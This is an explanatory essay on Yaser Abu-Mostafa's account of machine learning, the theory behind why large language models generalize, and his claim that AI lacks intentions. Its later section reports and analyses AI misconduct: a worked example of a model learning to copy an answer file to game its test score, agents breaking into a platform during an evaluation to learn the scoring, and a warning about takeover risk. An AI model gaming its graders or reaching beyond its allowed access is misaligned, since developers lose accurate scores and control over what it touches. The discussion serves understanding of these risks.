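# Yaser Abu-Mostafa on what AI and large language models can and cannot do

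## Learning as finding patterns in data: his account before ChatGPT

Yaser Abu-Mostafa is a computer scientist, electrical engineer and professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The wider public knows him mainly for teaching machine learning, in which a computer finds a rule from examples instead of a programmer supplying it. He took his first degree in Cairo in 1979 and his doctorate at Caltech in 1983, and joined the Caltech faculty that year. According to his Caltech group's site, he was the founding program chairman of NeurIPS, now one of the field's main conferences, and his online course, *Learning from Data*, has drawn more than eight million views. He wrote a textbook of the same name with Malik Magdon-Ismail and Hsuan-Tien Lin. His current research is medical, and his official Caltech profile lists projects on measuring blood pressure by ultrasound, spotting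 heart failure in videos of a breathing test, and finding tiny blood clots before they cause a stroke.

Since 2023 he has also spoken publicly about ChatGPT and the large language models behind it, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. His comments on them are hard to judge without knowing the account of learning he had already been teaching for decades.

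Abu-Mostafa gave the plainest version of this account in "Machines That Think for Themselves", an article for the July 2012 issue of Scientific American. The title oversells the article, which contains almost nothing about thinking, and he puts "smarter" in quotation marks when he writes that machine learning makes computers "smarter" than people at many tasks. He describes a procedure for finding patterns in existing data and using them to make predictions. His opening example is a women's clothing company that had asked for his help. Working only from sales figures and customer surveys, he recommended clothes he had never seen to women he had never met. His recommendations beat those of professional stylists, though he still knew very little about fashion.

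### Films without descriptions

His main example is the Netflix prize. Netflix, then a film rental company, offered a million dollars to the first team to beat its in-house recommendation system by 10 percent, and released 100 million ratings for contestants to use.

One way to predict how a viewer will rate a film is to score the film on traits (how funny it is, how complicated, how attractive the cast), score the viewer on how much they care about each trait, and match the two lists. Someone who loves comedy should like a very funny film. But this method requires somebody to watch every film and interview every viewer, and Abu-Mostafa tells his students that it is not really machine learning.

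Learning reverses the procedure, working from the ratings to the traits. Every viewer and every film starts with a list of random numbers, perhaps 300 of them. To predict a rating, the algorithm multiplies each number in the viewer's list by the corresponding number in the film's list and adds up the products. At first the predictions are nonsense. The algorithm then takes one real rating and adjusts both lists slightly so that the prediction moves towards it.

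Suppose each list has just two numbers, (1, 0.5) for the viewer and (2, 1) for the film. The prediction is 1×2 + 0.5×1 = 2.5, but the viewer actually gave the film a 4, so the prediction is 1.5 too low. A standard adjustment adds to each number a small fraction of the error times the matching number in the other list. With a fraction of one tenth, the viewer's list becomes (1.3, 0.65) and the film's (2.15, 1.075), and the new prediction is about 3.5. The program then adjusts for the next rating, which moves some of the same numbers in another direction. It cycles through all 100 million ratings repeatedly, until the lists settle into values that fit most of them fairly well. It can then predict how a viewer would rate a film they have never rated.

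Nobody tells the program what a comedy is. If people who like film A also tend to like B, C and D, training will produce some attribute that the four films share. That attribute may correspond to comedy, or to something no one has a word for. Teams working separately found different sets of attributes, and near the end they improved their results by combining their systems, so it would be a mistake to treat any one set as the true description of the films. Abu-Mostafa accepts this, writing that when a system performs well, "we do not insist on understanding how it does so."

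Other people do insist on an interpretation. Early in his career he built a credit-approval system for a bank, and when it was finished the bank asked him to interpret each attribute. The bank was happy with the system's performance, but it legally had to give a rationale for refusing credit, and it couldn't write to an applicant that the answer was no because X is less than 0.5. The story shows that a system can predict well without providing any usable explanation, and that an institution may need an explanation even when it is happy with the predictions.

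The Netflix problem is a case of supervised learning, in which the training data (the examples a system learns from) include the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and gets only a score. For example, a walking robot that falls over learns to avoid that gait. In unsupervised learning, the system gets neither answers nor a score and can only look for structure, for instance by grouping similar items.

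### Patterns that are not there

Abu-Mostafa thinks the biggest trap for practitioners is throwing too much computing power at a problem. A very flexible model fitted to a small sample will find patterns, and some of them will be coincidences. This is called overfitting, and it makes the model perform worse on new cases. In the 1990s he compared it to tour guides at the Pyramids who don't speak English but can recite a long narrative in it fluently and answer the usual questions perfectly. A visitor discovers this by asking something else.

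The 2012 article instead uses the example of a gambler. She watches a roulette wheel (one without zeros) alternate between red and black for ten spins, concludes that the wheel is biased, bets $100 on the next alternation and loses. Only two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences alternate throughout, one starting with red and one with black, so the chance of such a run is about one in 500. On a single wheel chosen in advance, it would be at least a reason to look more closely. But if someone watches ten spins on each of 500 fair wheels, the chance that at least one wheel alternates throughout is 1 − (1 − 2/1,024)⁵⁰⁰, or about 62 percent. Similarly, a learning algorithm that tries many candidate rules on the same data can find one that fits by chance, and it will select that rule.

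The article gives two defences. Regularization limits overfitting by holding a model to simpler patterns. Validation tests the result on data not used in training, as Netflix did when it judged the contestants on ratings that only its own staff had seen. Regularization reflects his long-held preference for simpler models. He told Rothenberg (1997), in *Gifted Teacher builds on the basics*, a profile for a Caltech newspaper, that if you have two models, "you pick the smaller." In his lecture slides, he says more carefully that the simplest model that fits the data is also the most plausible. The enormous networks later used for ChatGPT are hard to reconcile with that advice.

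### The price of trying many rules

In *Is Learning Feasible?*, the second lecture of his online course, Abu-Mostafa (2012) considers how much weight to give success on the training data. He begins with the sceptic's objection that if a function is truly unknown, knowing a million of its values does not determine the next one. He responds by accepting conclusions that are probable rather than certain. For example, a poll of 3,000 people is a good guide to the views of 100 million voters, even though a very unrepresentative sample is always possible.

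Suppose he makes up a credit formula on the spot, before looking at any records: so much weight for salary, a negative weight for debt, a little for years at the same address. The formula gets some fraction of the bank's past customers wrong, which is its in-sample error. It will also get some fraction of new customers wrong, and that is its out-of-sample error, the one the bank cares about. For N past customers and a tolerance e, a theorem known as Hoeffding's inequality puts a ceiling on the chance that the two differ by more than e:

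2 exp(−2e²N)

With 1,000 customers and a tolerance of five percentage points, this comes to 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3 percent. So the records are a reliable test of the formula, and will most likely show that it is bad, since he made it up. Abu-Mostafa calls this verification and says it isn't yet learning.

Learning means searching through many formulas and keeping the one that did best, which raises the odds that a good result is due to chance. In the lecture, he illustrates this by having the audience flip coins. One fair coin has about one chance in a thousand of landing heads ten times in a row, but among 1,000 fair coins the chance that at least one does so is about 62 percent (his slide has 63). The 500 roulette wheels give the same figure, because there are half as many wheels and each has twice the chance. He says that someone who picks the coin with ten heads and declares it biased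 has "tried too hard."

To cover the search, he adds up the chances of being misled by each of the M candidate rules. The ceiling becomes

2M exp(−2e²N)

With the same 1,000 examples and the same tolerance, 100 rules raise the bound to 135 percent. This guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. In the lecture he imagines a million rules, each with a failure chance of one in 100,000. A mathematician could then say only that the chance of something going wrong is less than 10, or 1,000 percent.

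More data brings the ceiling back down quickly, because M only multiplies the formula while N is in the exponent. For 100 rules, about 1,900 examples bring the ceiling back to 1.3 percent, and for a million rules about 3,800 are enough. Greater precision takes much more data. Because the tolerance is squared in the formula, halving it requires four times as many examples.

The argument still has a gap, because almost every model in use contains infinitely many rules. Even the straight lines that separate two groups of dots on a sheet of paper are infinite in number, since one can always tilt a line a little. But most of those lines classify the dots in the same way, so they make the same errors on them. The relevant count is therefore the number of different patterns the rules can produce on the data. For three dots that don't lie in a row, straight lines can produce all eight ways of sorting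 them into two groups. For four dots there are sixteen ways, and lines can't produce all of them, wherever the dots are. The largest number of points for which a family of rules can produce every sorting is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. On Abu-Mostafa's slides, it is three for lines on a plane and infinite for convex shapes.

If the VC dimension is finite, the number of distinct patterns grows only as a power of N, while the exponential term shrinks much faster. A count of patterns can then replace M, with somewhat worse constants, and enough data will always bring the two errors close together. Abu-Mostafa stresses that this result holds for any algorithm, any distribution of inputs and any rule to be learned. The theorem is impressive but very loose. For lines on a plane, the version he teaches requires roughly 130,000 examples to keep the two errors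 within five percentage points of each other with 95 percent confidence. His own rule of thumb in practice is ten examples per unit of VC dimension, which here makes 30. The theory is a better guide to how the need for data grows with a model's flexibility than to how much data a given project needs.

All of this assumes that the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. Abu-Mostafa tells students that the source can be anything and that they need not know what it is, but it has to stay the same. A credit rule learned in a boom is not guaranteed to work in a recession, however many customers' records it was learned from. *Three Learning Principles* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) gives three warnings. One is about sampling bias, where the training data come from a different population than the cases that matter. Another is about data snooping. He teaches that a data set that has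 influenced any step of the learning can no longer be used to judge the result fairly.

### Hints

When data are scarce or noisy, a learning system can sometimes benefit from what Abu-Mostafa calls a "hint", something known about the right answer in advance and given to the system in addition to the examples. His review *Hints* (1995) describes the method as a way to combine rules and data. One hint is that a picture of a tree is still a picture of a tree when the tree moves to the left. Another is that if two credit applicants are identical except that one earns less, the one who earns less should not get the larger credit line. People find such things too obvious to mention, but a program that sees only examples may never learn them.

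To train a model on a hint, he turns the hint into examples. For instance, one could invent two applicants who differ only in income and run both through the model. If the poorer one gets more credit, the training adjusts the model as though it had made an ordinary mistake, with a penalty equal to the square of the difference. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged. These "virtual examples" don't require knowing whether an applicant repaid, so one can make as many as one likes. Sill and Abu-Mostafa later tried the income type of hint on real credit card applications in *Monotonicity Hints*.

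Currency trading is the example with the best numbers. In *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1994) explains why it is hard to learn from market data. A good program for reading printed characters is nearly always right, and a bad rule is unlikely to match that accuracy on a decent sample. But a good market forecast is right only slightly more than half the time, so a huge number of worthless rules will do as well by chance on a few hundred days of prices. Adding older data doesn't solve the problem, because markets change and old patterns stop holding.

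His hint was a symmetry. If a pattern in the price history of the dollar against the German mark predicts a rise in the dollar, the same pattern in the price of the mark against the dollar should predict a rise in the mark. He trained networks on 500 days of closing prices and tested them on the next 253, for the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc. The annual return after trading costs was about 5 percent without the hint and about 10 percent with it.

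Abu-Mostafa ran two controls to test whether the content of the hint mattered, since any extra constraint might limit overfitting. With a hint made of random answers, the networks performed about as well as they had with no hint. With a false hint, which asserted the opposite of the symmetry, they did worse than with no hint. These controls are well designed and make a good case that the networks gained from the hint's information about the market. The results are weaker evidence that one can make money this way. The averages cover more than 150 runs per currency, but all the runs draw on the same 32 months of prices, and all four currency pairs include the dollar. Abu-Mostafa also signed the paper on behalf of both Caltech and a company, NeuroDollars.

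He has recently returned to the idea. His group's site announces a draft paper on a new approach to hints, and *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) describes such an approach for images. In the 1990s, random numbers could serve as virtual examples, but random pixels look nothing like a photograph, so being consistent on them teaches a classifier little. The new method first trains a second network on the training set to produce realistic new images. It then shows the classifier one of these images and an altered copy, say flipped or brightened, and penalizes the classifier if its two answers differ. The classifiers used for comparison already see altered copies of the real training images, which is standard practice, so any gain has to come from applying the hint to the generated images.

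The gains are real but small. Averaged over three kinds of hint, accuracy on four collections of photographs (cars, aircraft, birds and flowers) rose by between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points, and the largest single gain was 2.1 points. On chest X-rays the average gain was 1.29 percent, but this was a reduction in squared error, not a rise in accuracy, and two of the nine categories got slightly worse. The car result also seems open to the snooping problem that Abu-Mostafa himself warned about. Dimnaku and colleagues chose how heavily to weigh the hint by trying several values on the car photographs, and the best score in that trial, 92.13 percent, is also their final result for cars. They seem to have used the same test to choose the setting and to measure how well it worked. They kept the setting fixed for the other collections, so snooping is a less likely explanation for the improvements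 there.

### Where the information comes from

In the 1994 currency paper, Abu-Mostafa wrote that a learning process can make the most of its data but "cannot create new information on its own." By 2012 he was stating this as a rule: "Machine learning does not create information; it gets the information from the data." He repeated it almost word for word to ENGenious, a Caltech magazine. He also applies it when people come to his office with an exciting application, by first asking them what data they have.

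Abu-Mostafa teaches the same rule in another form in his course. He gives students three conditions for using machine learning: a pattern exists, nobody can write it down mathematically, and there are data on it. Only the third is essential, because nothing can be learned without data. If there is no pattern, one can still try, and use the theory above to detect the failure before a customer does. If somebody can write the pattern down, learning will still produce a system, though probably not the best one.

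Taken literally, the 2012 wording is too narrow for his own work. The extra return in the currency experiment came from a fact about markets that he supplied himself. The same article also describes a program that learns tic-tac-toe by playing. It wins more often when it opens in a corner than on a side, so it learns to open in the corner. Its data are the games it has played, and people had to supply only the rules and a way to tell who had won. The rule still holds if "data" includes whatever a machine can find out by trying things, but then the amount of existing human data does not necessarily limit what AI can learn.

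## The 2023 lecture: why neural networks and ChatGPT work

On 24 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Abu-Mostafa gave a lecture at Caltech called "Artificial Intelligence: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly". It closed the hundredth-anniversary season of the Watson Lectures, in which Caltech researchers present their work to a general audience. In Caltech's announcement, *Watson Lecture on May 24* (2023), he says he wants people to have "a realistic assessment of the state of the field", including which fears about AI are justified.

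Abu-Mostafa had the lecture's title, and his doubts about the hype around AI, before ChatGPT existed. Caltech scheduled a lecture under the same title for 9 February 2022, then canceled it and said it would find a new date. According to the abstract in Caltech's *CANCELED* (2022), he was going to address the hype, "both positive and negative".

The lecture is available as a 64-minute video, linked from Abu-Mostafa's Caltech site. There are also two written versions, but neither is a transcript. One is a question-and-answer page that Caltech adapted from the lecture and edited for clarity and length. It covers his history of AI and the main kinds of model, but leaves out his reasons for why neural networks work so well. Those reasons appear in *AI: The Good, Bad, and Ugly*, a set of notes by a viewer, last updated in February 2026. The viewer adds "some additional related notes" without always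 marking them. For example, the notes mention Llama 405B, a language model that Meta released more than a year after the lecture. The reasons are probably Abu-Mostafa's, but the wording and examples may not be.

### From brute force to learning

According to Caltech's edited version of the lecture, early AI relied on brute force. It could play chess or the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it depended on "pre-programming every possible scenario". In the 1980s, researchers turned to learning, inspired by the brain.

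Chess has far too many scenarios for anyone to program each one, so a traditional chess program tries the legal moves, then the replies, then the replies to those, and scores the positions it reaches. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 30⁴ = 810,000 positions. People write the rules and the scoring formula, and the computer applies them quickly. This method can fairly be called "brute force", and it doesn't carry over to recognizing faces because nobody can write the formula for that.

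Jeopardy! is a poor example of brute force. IBM's Watson won the game in 2011, decades after the supposed turn to learning, and Abu-Mostafa wrote in his 2012 article that Watson "used machine learning" to win. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, told Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough came from combining machine learning with language processing, information retrieval and other techniques. The 2012 description is more accurate than the one in the edited lecture, whoever made the change.

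The start of the turn can reasonably be dated to the 1980s, at least at Caltech. Caltech Magazine's *The Many Facets of AI* (2025) describes how the physicist John Hopfield, then a professor there, published a design in 1982 for a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Each stored picture corresponds to a low point in a landscape. A blurred picture of a spider starts the network somewhere on a slope, and the network settles towards the stored spider like a ball rolling downhill. Abu-Mostafa, who did theoretical work on these networks, says Hopfield "established in people's minds that this can be done." Researchers realized only in the early 2010s that graphics chips made for video games could handle the computation needed to do it on a large scale.

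### Telling faces apart and producing text

The edited lecture distinguishes discriminative models, which tell kinds of input apart, from generative models, which produce new data resembling what they were trained on. Caltech's example of a discriminative model is face recognition. Given a photograph, such a model might return "Ana, 90 percent; Ben, 10 percent". It may have learned little except that Ben has a beard, and it could not draw either of them.

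A program can build a very small generative model from a list of first names by counting how often each letter follows each other letter. It can then start with M, draw the next letter according to those counts, and continue until it has a name. It might produce "Marela", which was not on the list but looks as though it could have been.

ChatGPT is a generative model of text, and it works in a similar way with a far better method of predicting what comes next. Suppose that after "the cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 50 percent, "slept" 30 percent, "ran" 15 percent, and everything else 5 percent in total. To write, the program draws a word with those odds, perhaps "slept", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on "the cat slept". (Real systems work with fragments of words as well as whole ones.)

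During training, the text itself provides the correct next word, so nobody has to label anything, and almost any writing can serve as training data. If the text reads "the cat sat" and the model gave "sat" a probability of 50 percent, a standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty. If the probability of "sat" rises to 60 percent, the penalty falls to 0.51. After this training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions.

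It isn't obvious that this should produce anything as capable as ChatGPT. The viewer's notes list three reasons it does, under the label "lucky breaks": imperfect solutions are good enough, huge models still generalize, and some abilities require a model to reach a critical size.

### Imperfect solutions

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeats small corrections like those in the Netflix example, each in the direction that reduces the error. The process is like walking downhill in fog, where position represents the parameter settings and altitude represents the error. The walker will probably end up in some valley, but perhaps not the deepest one. Finding the deepest is computationally intractable in general, and many researchers once preferred methods that guaranteed the best possible fit. According to the notes, Abu-Mostafa answers that the "pretty good" valleys work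 well on new cases.

One reason is that many settings are equally good, so training doesn't have to find a particular one. If a layer of a network has ten units, you can arrange them, along with their connections, in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output. Large networks also have many settings that fit the training data but compute different functions, so the important question is how many of those work on new data.

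A large share of the solutions that fit the training data seem to generalize. Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues didn't use gradient descent. They drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks could compete with normally trained ones on new cases. Guessing would be hopeless for a network the size of ChatGPT's, so gradient descent is still needed to find a solution. But the experiment is good evidence that, at least in small networks, a solution doesn't have to be specially chosen to generalize.

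### Huge models that generalize

Size is the feature of modern networks that is hardest to reconcile with classical theory. Abu-Mostafa had long advised using smaller models to avoid overfitting. According to the notes, this is "old wisdom," and very large language models seem to generalize better than smaller ones.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues drew attention to the problem by training standard image networks on photographs whose correct labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, which they could only have done by memorizing them. Yet, as Wilson recounts, the same kind of network generalized well when trained on the true labels.

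This is a problem for the bound described in the previous section, which depends on how many patterns the rules can produce. If a network can fit every possible labelling of N examples, that number is 2ᴺ. Each additional example doubles it, while the other part of the formula, with a tolerance of five percentage points, shrinks by only half a percent, so the bound gets worse with more data. It is still true, but it guarantees nothing about such a network.

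In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related surprise they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases first falls and then rises as it begins to overfit, as textbooks predict. But if the model keeps growing past the point where it can fit the training data perfectly, the error often falls again.

A small example shows how extra parameters can be harmless. A model predicts a number by multiplying two inputs by two weights and adding the results. The only training example has inputs (1, 1) and the answer 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. For a new case with inputs (1, 0.9), weights of (1, 1) predict 1.9, which is sensible for such similar inputs, while weights of (100, −98) predict 11.8. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero always changes them equally here, so it arrives at (1, 1). A model with more parameters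 than it needs has more perfect fits available, and the training method can favour those with less extreme weights. There is little choice near the point where a perfect fit is only just possible.

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory of learning. Double descent appeared in research papers as early as 1989 and also occurs in simple linear models. His own example is a polynomial with powers of *x* up to 150, trained with a penalty that increases with the power. It fits a simple curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise exactly. He calls this a soft bias, meaning that the model excludes no solutions but uses complicated ones only when simpler ones don't fit the data.

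The bound he recommends instead is a close relative of the one Abu-Mostafa teaches. Before seeing the data, one gives every possible rule a share P of a total of 1, with larger shares for simpler rules. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

If M rules all get the same share, 1/M, this is essentially Abu-Mostafa's formula. With unequal shares, the penalty depends on the rule that training found, not on how many others it could have found. A rule that compresses to *b* bits can have a share of roughly 2⁻ᵇ. With a million examples and 95 percent confidence, the penalty is about 6 percentage points for a rule that compresses to 10,000 bits and about 59 for one that needs a million. The penalty doesn't depend on the number of parameters before compression.

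The guarantees can be meaningful in practice. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues on a network with millions of parameters that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They could guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing.

On this account, Abu-Mostafa's preference for simplicity still holds, but the number of parameters is a bad measure of simplicity. Wilson reports that larger networks can even take up less memory than smaller ones once trained and compressed. He admits that the reason is still an open question.

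Two papers from 2026 offer different parts of an answer. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that a learner that picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data will generalize if some much smaller network can explain the data. A large network can contain the small one in enormously many ways, because the spare units can do almost anything as long as they don't affect the rest of the network. These settings take up far more of the parameter space than those that fit the data by accident. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of examples required depends on the product of the two networks' sizes, where size means width times depth. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep inside one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the product is 300,000, although the large network has about nine million parameters. Nobody could run this learner in practice,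 but studying it separates the contribution of the network's structure from that of gradient descent.

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) give gradient descent a larger role. Training usually processes examples in small batches. A real pattern pushes the parameters in the same direction batch after batch, whereas the quirks of individual examples push them in varying directions. Ten thousand equal pushes in one direction move a parameter 10,000 steps, but the same number in random directions typically move it only about 100. Litman and Guo also show that some of the noise a network memorizes has no effect on its predictions for new cases.

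The two explanations are compatible, since a network could benefit from both its structure and the way it learns. How much remains to be explained is more disputed. A lecturer in a 2024 course on MIT OpenCourseWare told students that deep networks work better than classical theory would suggest, and that "We don't actually know" why. Wilson would say that the general principle has been known for decades. He seems right about that, but the principle doesn't let us predict how well a particular network will do.

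ChatGPT is also less of a puzzle than image networks. The notes describe Llama 405B as having too many parameters for its amount of text, but they also cite a finding that the best use of computing power is about 20 training tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, which would be 8.1 trillion tokens for 405 billion parameters. Wilson points out that many language models do not have more parameters than data. If each parameter counted as one unit of VC dimension, 20 tokens per parameter would satisfy Abu-Mostafa's rule of thumb of ten examples per unit. That comparison is generous, because a deep network's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of parameters and neighbouring words are not independent examples.

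### Abilities that need a critical size

The last reason in the notes is that reasoning, coding and some other abilities "switch on" once a model is large enough, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature.

The idea was popular when Abu-Mostafa gave his lecture. In 2022, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, Wei and colleagues had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). On multi-digit arithmetic, for instance, small models did no better than chance, but performance rose rapidly above a certain size. This was surprising because the error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as models grow. Wei and colleagues also noted that many abilities improve smoothly with size and that some get worse.

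In the spring of 2023, at almost the same time as the lecture, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities "appear due to the researcher's choice of metric" (quoted in *Emergence*). Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and the score counts an answer only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent accuracy per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent about 35, and at 99 percent about 90. The model improves steadily at digits, while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the claimed jumps disappeared when they used a smoother score.

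This is a strong objection to the boiling-water analogy, because boiling is a real change in the water and does not depend on the thermometer. It is a weaker objection to the practical point, because someone who needs the right total on an invoice has no use for nine correct digits out of ten, and for that person the ability does arrive rather suddenly.

Some abilities may also be wrongly attributed to model size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the argument that larger models have become better at using examples in a prompt, and that additional training has made them better at following instructions. It also notes that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

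More recent work has not settled whether anything changes abruptly inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities even in miniature models. If these are of the same kind, they would be evidence against the need for enormous size. The results in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) are consistent with abrupt transitions but cover too few models to be conclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

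The dispute matters for forecasting. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear unexpectedly as models grow. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given ability, developers could predict it by measuring partial success in smaller models, such as the share of correct digits. If the change inside the model is abrupt, developers could fail to predict the ability even with that measurement.

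## What he says AI lacks: intentions and human intelligence

How dangerous an unexpected ability would be depends partly on what the system is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. In the edited version of his 2023 lecture that Caltech published, Abu-Mostafa says that AI has no intentions, good or bad: "It learns what you teach it, period." That version and an announcement of the lecture contain four separate claims:

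- AI works only within the specific tasks that people designed it for.
- It has no consciousness, desires or intentions.
- It cannot obtain or control the resources it depends on by itself.
- Humans are "still the intelligent entity."

The last is a direct quotation, which Caltech published before the lecture. The other three come from the edited version, where his wording is hard to separate from an editor's. "It learns what you teach it, period" sounds spoken, while the sentences around it, about "practical and logistical constraints," sound more like press-office writing. The claim about resources covers data, human oversight and algorithm design as well as computing power.

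An interview with Emmanuel Daniel, founder of The Asian Banker, seems to add a fifth claim. In *Machine learning expert Yaser Abu-Mostafa is really excited about decoding the DNA* (2024), Daniel lists "AI remains a simulation, not intelligence" among the points discussed, but as part of his own summary, not as a quotation. He leaves it out of *Yaser Abu-Mostafa* (2025), a shorter account of what is apparently the same conversation. Both accounts report, in Daniel's words, that AI falls short of human-like intelligence, but the only full sentence that either quotes from Abu-Mostafa is about DNA. It is reasonable to attribute the general view to Abu-Mostafa, but not the word "simulation."

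### Wanting and pursuing

If you miss a turn or the police close a bridge, a satnav finds another route to the same address. People don't think it wants to arrive, but the best way to predict its next instruction is to assume it is heading for that address.

"Intention" can mean a felt desire, or it can mean goal-directed behaviour, where a system changes what it does as circumstances change, in ways that keep leading to the same result. The satnav behaves in a goal-directed way but, as far as anyone can tell, feels no desire. Abu-Mostafa's denial covers both meanings, because the edited lecture lists consciousness, desires and intentions together. He may well be right about consciousness, but a chess program can beat you without wanting to, and safety depends on how a system behaves.

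The driver sets the satnav's destination. A learning system can acquire a goal in training, and that goal may not be the one its developer intended.

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that sort names alphabetically. The score is the number of test lists, out of ten, that the program gets right. A program that really sorts the names scores 7, because it mishandles accents and hyphens. About once in a hundred attempts, the model writes a program that opens the file with the correct answers and prints them, which scores 10. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If each round raises the odds of copying by 35 percent, and the sorting programs don't improve, the model will be copying in about half its attempts after 15 rounds and in nearly 99 percent after 30. The average score will have risen from 7 to almost 10, but the developer will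 have a program that can't sort any list that isn't in the file.

The developer didn't intend to teach the model to cheat, but did teach it to in the sense that the score rewarded cheating. "It learns what you teach it" is true in that sense, but it is reassuring only if it means that the model learns what the developer intended.

So far this model has only a bad habit. It would be pursuing the score as a goal if it searched for the answer file after someone moved it, or if it began an unrelated task by finding out how the grading worked. Training on many tasks could produce this goal, because finding out what the grader checks raises the score on many tasks, while opening one particular file raises it on only one.

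In the learning theory Abu-Mostafa teaches, a bound limits how far the error on new cases can stray from the error on the training data, but it takes the measure of error as given. The theory therefore doesn't prevent a model from generalizing perfectly by a measure that doesn't capture what its developer wanted.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks this kind of learning could end in disaster. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the way they are graded. The sorting example shows that this mechanism is easy to demonstrate. A takeover requires much more, including models able to carry one out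 and people unable to stop them, and the three-year figure is Christiano's judgement.

A serious incident already fits the pattern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released after the break-in, describes an evaluation, modelled on the incident, that tests for related behaviour. It calls Astra the company's best model yet at following human intentions.

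Abu-Mostafa has a good reply to this. He was describing AI "as it exists today," and in May 2023 that mostly meant a program that answered typed questions with text, although hobbyists had begun connecting such programs to web browsers that spring. The agents of 2026 also got their behaviour from training. People chose the tasks, decided how to score them and supplied the computers, and the incident can be explained without assuming that the machine had wishes of its own.

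This seems right to me as an explanation of the causes, but it doesn't make his view reassuring again. He considers human misuse the nearer danger, but a developer who accidentally rewards the wrong thing isn't misusing anything. "It learns what you teach it" would be comforting only if developers knew what they were teaching.

His claim about resources is less convincing now than when he made it. An agent that can run commands can start programs on any machine it can reach, and it can break into machines that nobody meant it to use. A narrower version of the claim is still plausible, because an agent that can break into a computer still depends on people to run the data center, including its chips, power supply and repairs.

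### Tasks nobody designed it for

The claim that AI stays within its designed tasks fits an older kind of system. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the host recalls a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle up a couple of pixels. The credit-approval system Abu-Mostafa built for a bank was similarly narrow.

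ChatGPT did not fit this description well even in 2023. Its developers had trained it to continue text and follow instructions, and people were using it to translate letters and fix code. Defining the task as "respond to any text" would make the claim fit ChatGPT, but the claim would then rule out very little.

ARC-AGI-3 is a newer, more direct test. It puts a player into small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. Nobody designed GPT-6 Astra for these particular games, and OpenAI reports that it scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in the same announcement that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels.

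Outsiders can't easily tell whether a task is new to a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Mitchell says she doesn't know how to talk about transferring skills to a new domain when a system has been "trained on everything." New games reduce the problem, though a developer could still train a model on similar ones. Even so, a system that works out an unfamiliar game does something the Atari program could not.

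### Understanding and the next word

When Abu-Mostafa called humans the intelligent entity, he added that people are handing over to AI routine tasks that are boring "although they require some intelligence." But if AI had no intelligence at all, it couldn't do tasks that require some. He probably means that humans are intelligent in some fuller sense, but he doesn't say what it is.

Calling machine intelligence a "simulation" doesn't settle whether it is real intelligence, because a simulated pocket calculator gives the actual sum even though a simulated storm leaves the ground dry. People who disagree about machine intelligence disagree partly about which of these it resembles.

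Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, thinks language models really do understand. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he first describes a crude way to predict the next word, using a big table of phrases in which "fish and" is followed by "chips." He says language models don't work this way, though critics have this method in mind when they call them "stochastic parrots."

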